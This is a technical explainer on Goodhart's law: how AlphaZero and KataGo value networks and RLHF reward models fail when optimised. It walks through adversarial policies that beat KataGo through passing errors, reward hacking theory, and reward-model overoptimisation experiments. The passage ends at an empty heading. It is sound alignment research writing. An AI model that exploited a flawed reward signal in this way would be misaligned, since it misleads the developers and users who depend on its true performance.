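# How learned reward and value models fail under optimisation: Goodhart's law and the exploitable errors of AlphaZero-style game agents

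## Value networks, reward models and self-play

Value networks and reward models are both neural networks. A value network estimates how a game will end from a given position, and a reward model estimates how good people would find an output, such as a chatbot's answer. Developers fit both to a limited set of examples and then use their estimates as scores to maximise. A game program chooses moves that lead to positions with high scores, and training pushes a language model towards answers with high scores. The true objective is what the designer wants, such as a win or a good answer, and the score is a proxy for it. The proxy mostly matches the true objective on inputs like the training examples but can be badly wrong on others, and maximising the score may lead to those inputs.

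The best-studied case comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes computer opponents that lose to human amateurs but defeat KataGo, a Go program that plays well above the level of human professionals. The explanation depends on what such a program learns and what data it learns from.

### Reward, value and reward model

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trying actions and observing what happens, and the reward is the quantity it tries to maximise. For a board game, the reward is the result, which *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) writes as a utility of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Anyone who has the final board and the rules can compute this number, so it does not have to be estimated.

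A value is a forecast of the reward. Timbers and colleagues define it as the expected utility over the games that a given pair of players would produce, so it depends on who plays out the position. The same position might be worth 0.9 to a program playing a copy of itself, but 0.2 against an opponent who knows a refutation that neither copy would find. A value network is trained on past games to approximate this expected utility.

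A reward model replaces the reward itself. Developers build one when no rule settles the result, as when a language model answers an open question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a network learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the network scores highly. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes this learned reward as "at best correlated with downstream quality". He also calls a reward model's accuracy a proxy for a proxy, since the human comparisons capture only part of what people want.

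AlphaZero, the game-playing system whose design KataGo follows, has no reward model. Its reward is exact, and its learned proxy is the value network. Talk of "reward-model holes" in AlphaZero-style programs is therefore loose: the errors sit in the prediction of the result, never in the result. (MuZero, a later system, does learn to predict rewards.)

If AlphaZero's value network rates a lost position as won, and the program plays that position out against a competent opponent, the program loses, the loss enters the training data, and the next version of the network shifts its estimate. A language model that finds an answer the reward model overrates gets no such correction, because the answer counts as a success until somebody checks it against human judgement. However, self-play only corrects AlphaZero's errors in positions that the program actually plays out, against an opponent good enough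 to punish the mistake.

### The AlphaZero training loop

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero at the end of 2017 in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Given only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, the program started from random play and learned by self-play, playing both sides of each game.

The loop begins with a single neural network, (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the position and θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The network outputs a policy p, which gives each move a prior probability, and a value v, which estimates the expected result of the game from s on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

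The program chooses its moves with a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations, rather than directly from p. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree, favouring those with a high prior, a high average value in the positions beyond them and few earlier visits. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the resulting v is included in the averages of the moves that led there. AlphaZero runs about 800 simulations for each move. The share of visits that each move from the current position received then forms a new probability distribution, π. A move that p favoured but that led to positions with low v ends up with few visits, so π is usually a better guide to play than p. However, unless a simulation reaches the end of a game, all the search's information about who is winning comes from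 v.

The program draws its moves from π for both sides until the game is over. The rules then give the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Every position in the game now has two training targets, the search distribution π from that turn and the final result z. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls v towards the result. If the program wins 80% of its games from a position and loses 20%, the average z is 0.6, and v = 0.6 gives the lowest average loss, even though the penalty is 0.16 after a win and 2.56 after a loss. So v settles on the expected result, provided that the network is trained on enough games from positions of that kind. The middle term, a cross-entropy that is smallest when p equals π, trains the network to reproduce the search's output without searching. The last term penalises large weights. The updated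 network then plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. Silver and colleagues ran it for 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions in each, and the resulting chess player lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program of the time.

The result z is exact as the reward for a whole game, but it can mislabel individual positions. A blunder near the end that changes the winner gives every earlier position a label with the wrong sign, and these errors average out only over many similar games. Mistakes that the program makes consistently do not average out, because z comes from games in which the program played both sides.

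### KataGo

Most research on errors in Go value networks has used KataGo, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street created it to reduce the computation needed for training. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo's main run surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors. The run used about 1.4 processor-years, compared with about 74 for ELF OpenGo.

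KataGo uses the same training loop as AlphaZero, with some differences that affect the value estimate. Its value head (the output of the shared network that predicts the result) gives probabilities of winning and losing, and Wu trains it with cross-entropy instead of squared error. The best prediction under either loss is the true chance of winning, but cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Before scaling, the cross-entropy is about 4.6 if the network predicts a 99% chance of winning a game that ends in defeat, compared with 0.69 if it predicts 50%.

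Wu identifies the scarcity of game results as a weakness of the AlphaZero process. A game produces a new search distribution on every turn but "only one noisy binary result". KataGo's main run yielded about 241 million training samples from 4.2 million games, so about 57 samples shared each result on average. Wu addressed this in two ways. On three turns out of four, the program makes only a fast, shallow search and records no training data, which lets it finish more games with the same amount of computation. The network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board at the end. If a player lost because of one misjudged corner, the ownership target shows that the error was in that corner, which the result alone does not. When Wu removed the score and ownership targets in shorter test runs, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength,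 the largest slowdown from removing any single component.

A new KataGo network must also win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current network before it takes over generating self-play games. This test measures strength against a closely related network, so it will not reveal a weakness that neither network can exploit.

Later KataGo networks trained for far longer. Wang and colleagues, who chose KataGo as the strongest publicly available Go program, estimate that the training took over 15,000 processor-days. The project publishes its networks from every stage of training, so outside researchers can test an opponent against both weak and strong versions. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still treats AlphaZero as the founding framework and KataGo as the closest practical precedent for training on limited hardware.

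### The rules of Go

Computer Go commonly uses the rules written by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, which Tromp states on his page *The game of Go*. Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch horizontally or vertically form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones from the board. Stones do not otherwise move. No move may recreate an earlier arrangement of the whole board.

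A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Tromp-Taylor rules use area scoring, in which each player gets one point for every stone of her colour on the board and one for every empty point from which paths through neighbouring empty points lead only to her stones. White, who moves second, also receives a fixed bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, and the half point prevents ties.

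Human Go players usually stop before the board can be counted mechanically. Once both can see which groups are dead, meaning certain to be captured if play continued, they agree to remove those stones. Tromp-Taylor rules permit this as a shortcut. When programs have no way to agree, the board is counted as it stands, and a single uncaptured enemy stone can stop a large territory from scoring, because the empty points around it connect to both colours and count for neither side.

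Wu softened this rule slightly for KataGo's self-play. The program need not capture stones inside pass-alive territory, which is roughly an area enclosed by pass-alive groups. Under KataGo's published rules, a group is pass-alive only if the opponent could not capture it even by playing any number of moves in a row. Many groups that any experienced player would call safe do not meet this definition.

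### Training distribution

A network's training distribution is the range of inputs its training examples come from and how often each kind occurs. For KataGo, it consists of positions from the program's own recent games. Wu drew samples at random from a moving window that grew from 250,000 positions to about 22 million, so positions from early, weak play eventually dropped out. He also deliberately widened the range by adding random noise to the move priors, varying the komi and rules, and including some games on smaller boards.

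An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the training examples. A position can be new without being out of distribution. Go has around 10^172 possible states, so nearly every middle-game position is new, but KataGo plays most of them very well because they resemble positions from its training. There is no sharp border between the two kinds of input. The network outputs a value for any board, and that value does not show how far the board is from the training examples.

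Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that steers KataGo into positions where passing can lose a won game, and KataGo does pass when it plays without search. In such a position, Black holds one corner and White surrounds nearly everything else, with a few dead black stones scattered through White's area. A human would call the game over, since White could capture those stones at leisure. If both players pass, however, the game ends with the stones still on the board. Black's corner counts in full, but the many empty points in White's area that reach black stones don't count for White, so Black can win. Two copies of a program that plays sound Go would seldom reach such a position, because Black is losing badly by any normal standard, so the training data presumably contain few examples of what happens when White passes there.

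According to the same paper, self-play has probably found and removed the easily discovered exploits. Any errors that survive in a strong network should then lie mostly in positions that its own games do not reach.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the usual name for the failure of a proxy under pressure, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to use the quantity of money as a guide for controlling inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money whose past relationship to national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a recollection reposted on a central banking blog,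 he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The popular wording of Goodhart's law came from other people. Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern drew on Hoskin in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article about audit in British universities (online 2009), and wrote the version most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Writers on machine learning often credit Strathern's sentence to Goodhart or, like Lambert, to Hoskin.

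In machine learning the corresponding failure is overoptimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the true objective falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimised language model gets better at earning high reward-model scores, even on fresh prompts, so Lambert concludes that the problem is measurement, not generalisation. That is true of the language model, but the reward model may well be failing to generalise, since it gives high scores to answers unlike those that people compared for its training data.

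Goodhart's own explanation is about incentives. People change their behaviour to meet a target that is meant to control it. A learned score can fail without anyone adjusting to it, and his account of the 1970s hints at how. Central banks had chosen certain measures as targets because of their excellent records, and the relationships involving those measures broke down most severely. The measure with the best record among several candidates probably owes part of its lead to luck, which does not carry over to the next period.

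## Why maximising an approximate score selects its errors

When someone picks the option with the highest score, part of that score may be luck. The proxy score M equals G + e, where G is the true objective and e is the error. An option may have a high M because G is high, e is high, or both, and M alone does not show which. How much of the winning score is error depends on how widely G and e vary, how often very large errors occur, and whether G and e vary together.

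### Ordinary noise

Suppose that G and e are independent, so that the size of one gives no information about the other, and that both follow normal distributions with mean 0. Their variances, which measure spread, are σ_G² and σ_e². An option with score m and true value g must have an error of m − g, so the probability density of that combination is proportional to

exp(−g² / 2σ_G²) × exp(−(m − g)² / 2σ_e²)

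The left-hand factor is largest at g = 0 and the right-hand factor at g = m. Their product is another normal curve in g, whose centre lies between these points, at

E[G | M = m] = m × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_e²)

This is the average true value of all options that score m. The fraction is the share of score variance that comes from real differences between options.

If both variances are 1, half of any score is error on average. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, and the highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring of 1,000 options therefore scores about 4.6 on average and is worth about 2.3. The highest-scoring of 10 scores about 2.2 and is worth about 1.1. A longer search finds better options on average, but their true value rises by only half as much as their score. Selecting by G directly would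 find an option worth about 3.2 among the same 1,000.

### A rare large error

Suppose that one option in 10,000, on average, is truly worth −3 but scores 7, and the others are unchanged. A list of n options contains at least one such bad option with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. When it does, a bad option almost always has the highest score, because only about one ordinary option in 2.7 million scores above 7.

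| Options searched | Chance that a bad option wins | Average true value of the winner if no bad options exist | Average true value of the winner with bad options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.7 | −0.9 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 3.1 | −2.8 |

With bad options present, the true value of the winner peaks at about 1.9, when the search covers around 400 options. As the search covers more, the true value falls below zero while the winning score keeps rising. Routine checks would probably miss the problem. Adding the bad options lowers the correlation between M and G over all options only from 0.707 to 0.704, and a tester who inspects 1,000 options at random has a 90% chance of seeing no bad ones.

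### Four types of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. One of these, regressional Goodhart, results from ordinary noise, because selecting for the proxy M also selects for the difference between M and the goal G. They consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) links it to the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to turn out worse than estimated.

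*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional type as the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. In the example with equal variances, the correction is to halve every score. This makes the forecast unbiased but leaves the ranking, and therefore the choice, unchanged. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. If G has variance 1, a score of 4 with an error variance of 3 implies an expected true value of 1, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 implies 1.5, so the option with the lower score is the better choice.

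In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches options unlike those on which anyone observed the relationship between M and G. The bad options that score 7 are an example. Among ordinary options a higher score means a higher true value, but more than 99% of the options that score 7 or above are worth −3. Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes. A model may fit well only near the observations because it is too simple or has too little data behind it, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as when the wind exceeds the speed an instrument was designed for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal type as harder to anticipate.

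Regressional and extremal effects need only selection among existing options. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on an option and the action changes how M relates to G. For example, a teacher who alters a pupil's grade raises e and leaves G unchanged. In a milder case, a teacher trains pupils in exam technique, and their scores on two related tests both rise, but a pupil's score on one test is now a weaker predictor of their score on the other.

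Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. In French colonial Hanoi, the government paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. In the example with rare bad options, only about 1 in 1,000 lists of 10 contains one by chance, but a supplier who knows which options score 7 can put one in every list. Similarly, an opponent can steer a game towards a position that the program misjudges.

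An agent can exploit a regulator's approximate score without knowing which options are bad. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a regulator whose goal is G but who selects for G + X, where X is noise centred on 0. Before the regulator chooses, an agent with a separate goal A selects options with a high product A × X. Over all options, this product has no correlation with A. But the regulator's selection favours options with positive X, and among those, a high product goes with a high A. The regulator therefore ends up with options that suit the agent.

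### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Power laws, such as those where the chance shrinks like 1/x³, are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large.

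In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, hoping to keep the model among outputs that the reward model scores accurately. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL divergence does not guarantee accurate scores if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

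A theorem by Kwa and colleagues assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, and that rewards for the starting model's outputs are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Then for any target reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from the starting model, some model stays within the limit and has an average reward above the target. If the true objective has light tails, its average can hardly change within a small limit. The model then has a very high average reward but is no more useful than the starting model, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem does not require the true objective G and the reward's error e to be independent.

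The proof takes all outputs with a reward above some threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. Each has a reward above t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence from the starting model is at most about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the probability of a reward above t under the starting model. For a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases. For example, if p = 1/t³, c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, then one output in 100,000 has a reward above a million after the change, the average rises by about 10 or more, and the KL divergence is below 0.0005. With a normal distribution, log(1/p) grows like t², so the same change requires a larger KL divergence as t increases.

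The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, so real improvement is possible. They think the bad outcome is likely when developers hold the KL divergence fixed.

They also prove a version for selection that keeps only the options with M above a threshold. G and e must be independent, G must have a finite mean, and e must have a heavy tail of a regular kind that is sufficiently thicker than the tail of G. As the threshold rises, the average G of the surviving options returns to the average of all options. At a very high threshold, nearly every survivor passed because of a huge error, and the tail of e is so flat that an ordinary difference in G hardly affects an option's chance of passing. If e is still independent of G but has a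 light enough tail, and G has no upper limit, the average G of the survivors grows without limit as the threshold rises.

To test which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one (Starling) with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (word fragments) with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 answers from a chatbot. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that the result for Starling on random strings was ambiguous. They then used an optimiser to search for strings that Starling overrates. A chatbot that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. So neither model showed the heavy tail that the theorem needs, although the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings.

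El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error decides the outcome. They measure the correlation between M and G among the top-scoring options as the selection becomes stricter. They call the effect weak when this correlation disappears, so that further optimisation is useless, and strong when it turns negative, so that further optimisation does harm. G and e are independent in each of these cases:

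| True objective G | Error e | Result among the top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation falls to zero, but very slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The correlation reaches zero and the average G stops rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The correlation turns negative and the average G falls back to that of all options |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
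| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation turns negative |

The correlation is negative because, under a power law, values above a higher threshold exceed it by more on average. Suppose the density of e falls like 1/x⁴, so that errors above x average 1.5x, and that an option needs a score of at least 10 to survive. An option with G = 0 needs an error of at least 10, and such errors average 15, for an average score of 15. An option with G = 1 needs an error of at least 9, and such errors average 13.5, for an average score of 14.5. Among the survivors, the worse options therefore tend to have higher scores.

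El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude from the power-law case that, even with a correlation of 0.99 between M and G, nobody should select more strictly than the top 14%. This figure depends heavily on G having an upper limit. In their example where G also follows a power law, stricter selection becomes harmful only at about one option in 4 million.

### Unhackable proxies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether any improvement in a proxy could make the true objective worse, without using probability distributions. They compare policies, which are complete rules for choosing actions, by their expected total reward. Two reward functions are hackable if, for some pair of policies, one function gives the first policy the higher expected total and the other gives it the lower. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

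In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom, at 1 each, is unhackable, because no combination with a higher proxy total than another has a lower true total.

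That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom with probability 0.5. The attic policy has the higher proxy total (0.6 against 0.5) but the lower true total (0.6 against 1.5).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment. If the robot may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same total. This is because the expected total is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so each reward function has a single direction of increase in the space of these frequencies. If two functions have different directions and neither is constant, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Limiting the robot to policies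 that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not help, because small steps in every direction remain available. With a finite list of policies, such as those that never act at random, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

Under this strict definition, one pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues accept that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a looser test in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the example with rare bad options, if the base policy picks at random, choosing the best of 100,000 counts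 as hacking because its true value of −2.8 is below the random average of about 0. Choosing the best of 1,000 does not, although the true value is already past its peak.

### The geometric account

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses the same space of action frequencies to explain why true reward often rises before it falls. The frequencies that policies can produce form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Training on a proxy moves the policy through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90° from the one that raises the true reward fastest, the true reward also rises at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along that face. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

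Suppose an agent moves across a map on which the proxy rises fastest to the north-east and the true reward rises fastest to the east-south-east, 67.5° away. Each step north-east raises the proxy by 1 unit and the true reward by 0.38. The agent then reaches a wall running north to south and cannot move further east, so the best remaining direction for the proxy is north. Each step north raises the proxy by 0.71 and lowers the true reward by 0.38. This decline involves no noise or rare event, and the proxy is as inaccurate before the wall as after it.

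This account gives a stopping rule to developers who do not know the true direction but can put an upper limit θ on its angle from the proxy direction. They measure the proxy's gain per unit of distance, relative to a step straight in the proxy direction, and stop when this ratio falls below sin θ. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy direction, the ratio is cos φ. The true direction may be as much as φ + θ away from the path, so the true reward is certain not to fall only if φ + θ is at most 90°, or equivalently cos φ ≥ sin θ. On the map, θ is 67.5°, so the threshold is 0.92. Steps north-east have a ratio of 1 and may continue, but steps north have a ratio of 0.71, so training stops at the wall.

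Karwowski and colleagues tested the account in small artificial environments, including grids and random networks of up to 512 states. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a second random one. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it stops as soon as any permitted true reward could fall. As a result, it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also gives no guarantee if the real angle exceeds θ, and a developer with only a learned reward model would struggle to establish that limit.

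### Errors that depend on the true objective

The reassuring results about light-tailed errors require G and e to be independent, and Kwa and colleagues say that learned rewards seem to violate this in practice. Their measurements also suggest a violation, because they found no heavy tails. If errors were light-tailed and independent of G, weakening the KL penalty should make answers better without limit, yet experiments have found that language models get worse as their reward-model scores rise. They suspect that outputs with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike, but they allow for other explanations, including heavy tails that their search missed.

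Independence also limits how bad the outcome can be. If every option's error comes from the same distribution, an option with a higher G is at least as likely to win as one with a lower G, so the winner is on average no worse than an option picked at random. The top-scoring option of 100,000 could be worth −2.8 in the earlier example only because the error of 10 was confined to options worth −3. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without independence there is no limit. In their construction, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of G, but its tail is thicker where G is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the average G of the selected options falls towards minus infinity.

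They also simulate a recommender system whose designers underestimate how much users' tastes will shift with what they watch. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the designers' measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the true objective. Yet the version that scores highest on the measure has a true score of 986, while the highest true score available is 56,539. The designers' mistake is systematic, and maximising the measure selects the version for which it matters.

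Errors may also vary with the kind of input, since a learned model is less accurate far from its training data. Kwa and colleagues give an example where G is normal with variance 1, and the score is exact unless G lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from options in that range, because an error of 10 is far more common than a true value of 10. They state that the average G approaches 0 as the score rises, but a direct calculation gives 1, the top of the range. In either case, the gain in G is bounded, even though every tail is light and the error is zero on average.

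Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases of dependence in full. If G and e are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average G of the options above a high threshold m grows like

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

When a and b are equal, this is m/2 whatever the covariance, so the halving in the worked example does not require independence. The relationship is also linear, so jointly normal errors cannot produce a rise followed by a fall. In the other case, G is never negative and e is heavy-tailed, with the largest errors where G is smallest. Strict selection then drives G to zero, its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the independent models.

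If a value network has learned the expected result of each position, c equals −b and the fraction in the formula equals 1. Ordinary noise then does not make its scores overstate the truth on positions like those in its training data. Overstatement returns when the network has errors from limited data or scores positions from a different distribution.

Light tails therefore do not make a proxy safe to maximise, and neither does a high correlation with the true objective. The theorem about KL divergence still holds because it does not assume independence, but the reward models tested so far do not appear to meet its condition. The results of Skalse and colleagues and of Karwowski and colleagues also still hold in finite environments, because they make no assumption about how errors are distributed. If a fraction p of options have errors large enough to get them selected, n independent draws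 will include at least one such option with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, however the error relates to G. A low error rate on random samples is therefore reassuring only while n is well below 1/p, and it offers no protection in a game, where the opponent helps to choose the positions.

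## What happens when a learned reward model is optimised

Nobody knows how true quality and the reward model's error are distributed across a chatbot's possible answers, so developers cannot work out from theory alone when to stop optimising. Researchers instead optimise the answers against a reward model by a known amount, then have a better judge assess them.

### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output, a single score r for a prompt and an answer. Developers fit the scores to people's comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

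P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A lead of 1 point gives answer A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 points gives it a 95% chance. Training minimises −log P for the choices people made. If A scores 2 points more than B, the loss is 0.13 when the person chose A and 2.13 when the person chose B.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. The usual labels also leave out how sure people were. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a preference held with 51% confidence gets the same label as one held with 99% confidence. The trained network outputs one number for any answer, with no estimate of how reliable that number is.

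### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The developer draws n answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Reinforcement learning uses an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to change the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more probable. If the KL penalty has weight β, the ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 0.5, if one answer's reward is a point higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by 7.4.

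For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n, provided that no two answers tie. Let u be the fraction of the model's answers that score below a given answer. Under ordinary sampling, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-n makes an answer at position u more likely by a factor of n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. Since log u averages −1/n for the highest of n draws, the result is

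KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). Drawing 60 times as many answers adds only about 4.1 nats. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model produced by the previous one, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

### The gold-model experiment

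Finding the point at which optimisation starts to do harm requires many judgements of true quality, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

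The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's average score set to 0, these curves fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on both the method and the reward model. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is where log d = a/b − 1.

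| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | a/2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL divergence at the peak | a²/4b² | e^(2a/b − 2) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/4b | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

(The caption of the paper's plot of peak scores gives a/2b as the best-of-n maximum, but that is the distance d at which the maximum occurs.)

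Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000 and found that the curve predicted the new results well. Their reinforcement learning curve cannot be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

Larger reward models had smaller values of b. In reinforcement learning, a hardly depended on the reward model's size, so most of the benefit of a larger model came from the smaller b. The position of the reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on 1/b. If a is 1 and b falls from 1/2 to 1/3, the peak moves from 7.4 to 54.6 nats. The same change would move the best-of-n peak only from 1 to 2.25 nats.

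More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

In this experiment, a larger language model exploited the reward model's errors no sooner than a smaller one. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold score, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The experiment tested only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

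Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so KL divergence cannot be used to compare how hard different methods have optimised. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

At a given KL divergence, runs with the KL penalty had higher proxy scores but no measurably higher gold scores, so the penalty did not make the reward model safer to optimise. It only made the language model settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Lambert still names the penalty as the main control in practice, which is compatible with the finding because stopping early avoids the decline in gold scores.

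### Why the gold score falls

Independent normal noise cannot make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. They associate b with this effect, and they associate the gap between a and the slope of the proxy score with ordinary noise.

Length is a plausible example. If longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers much longer than is useful. Gao and colleagues saw such answers in other experiments. Lambert calls length the easiest feature to over-optimise, and notes that two chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval and WildBench, had to add corrections for it.

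The shape of the curve does not prove this explanation, because the geometric account by Karwowski and colleagues predicts a similar rise and fall without any loss of accuracy during optimisation.

### The limits of a gold model

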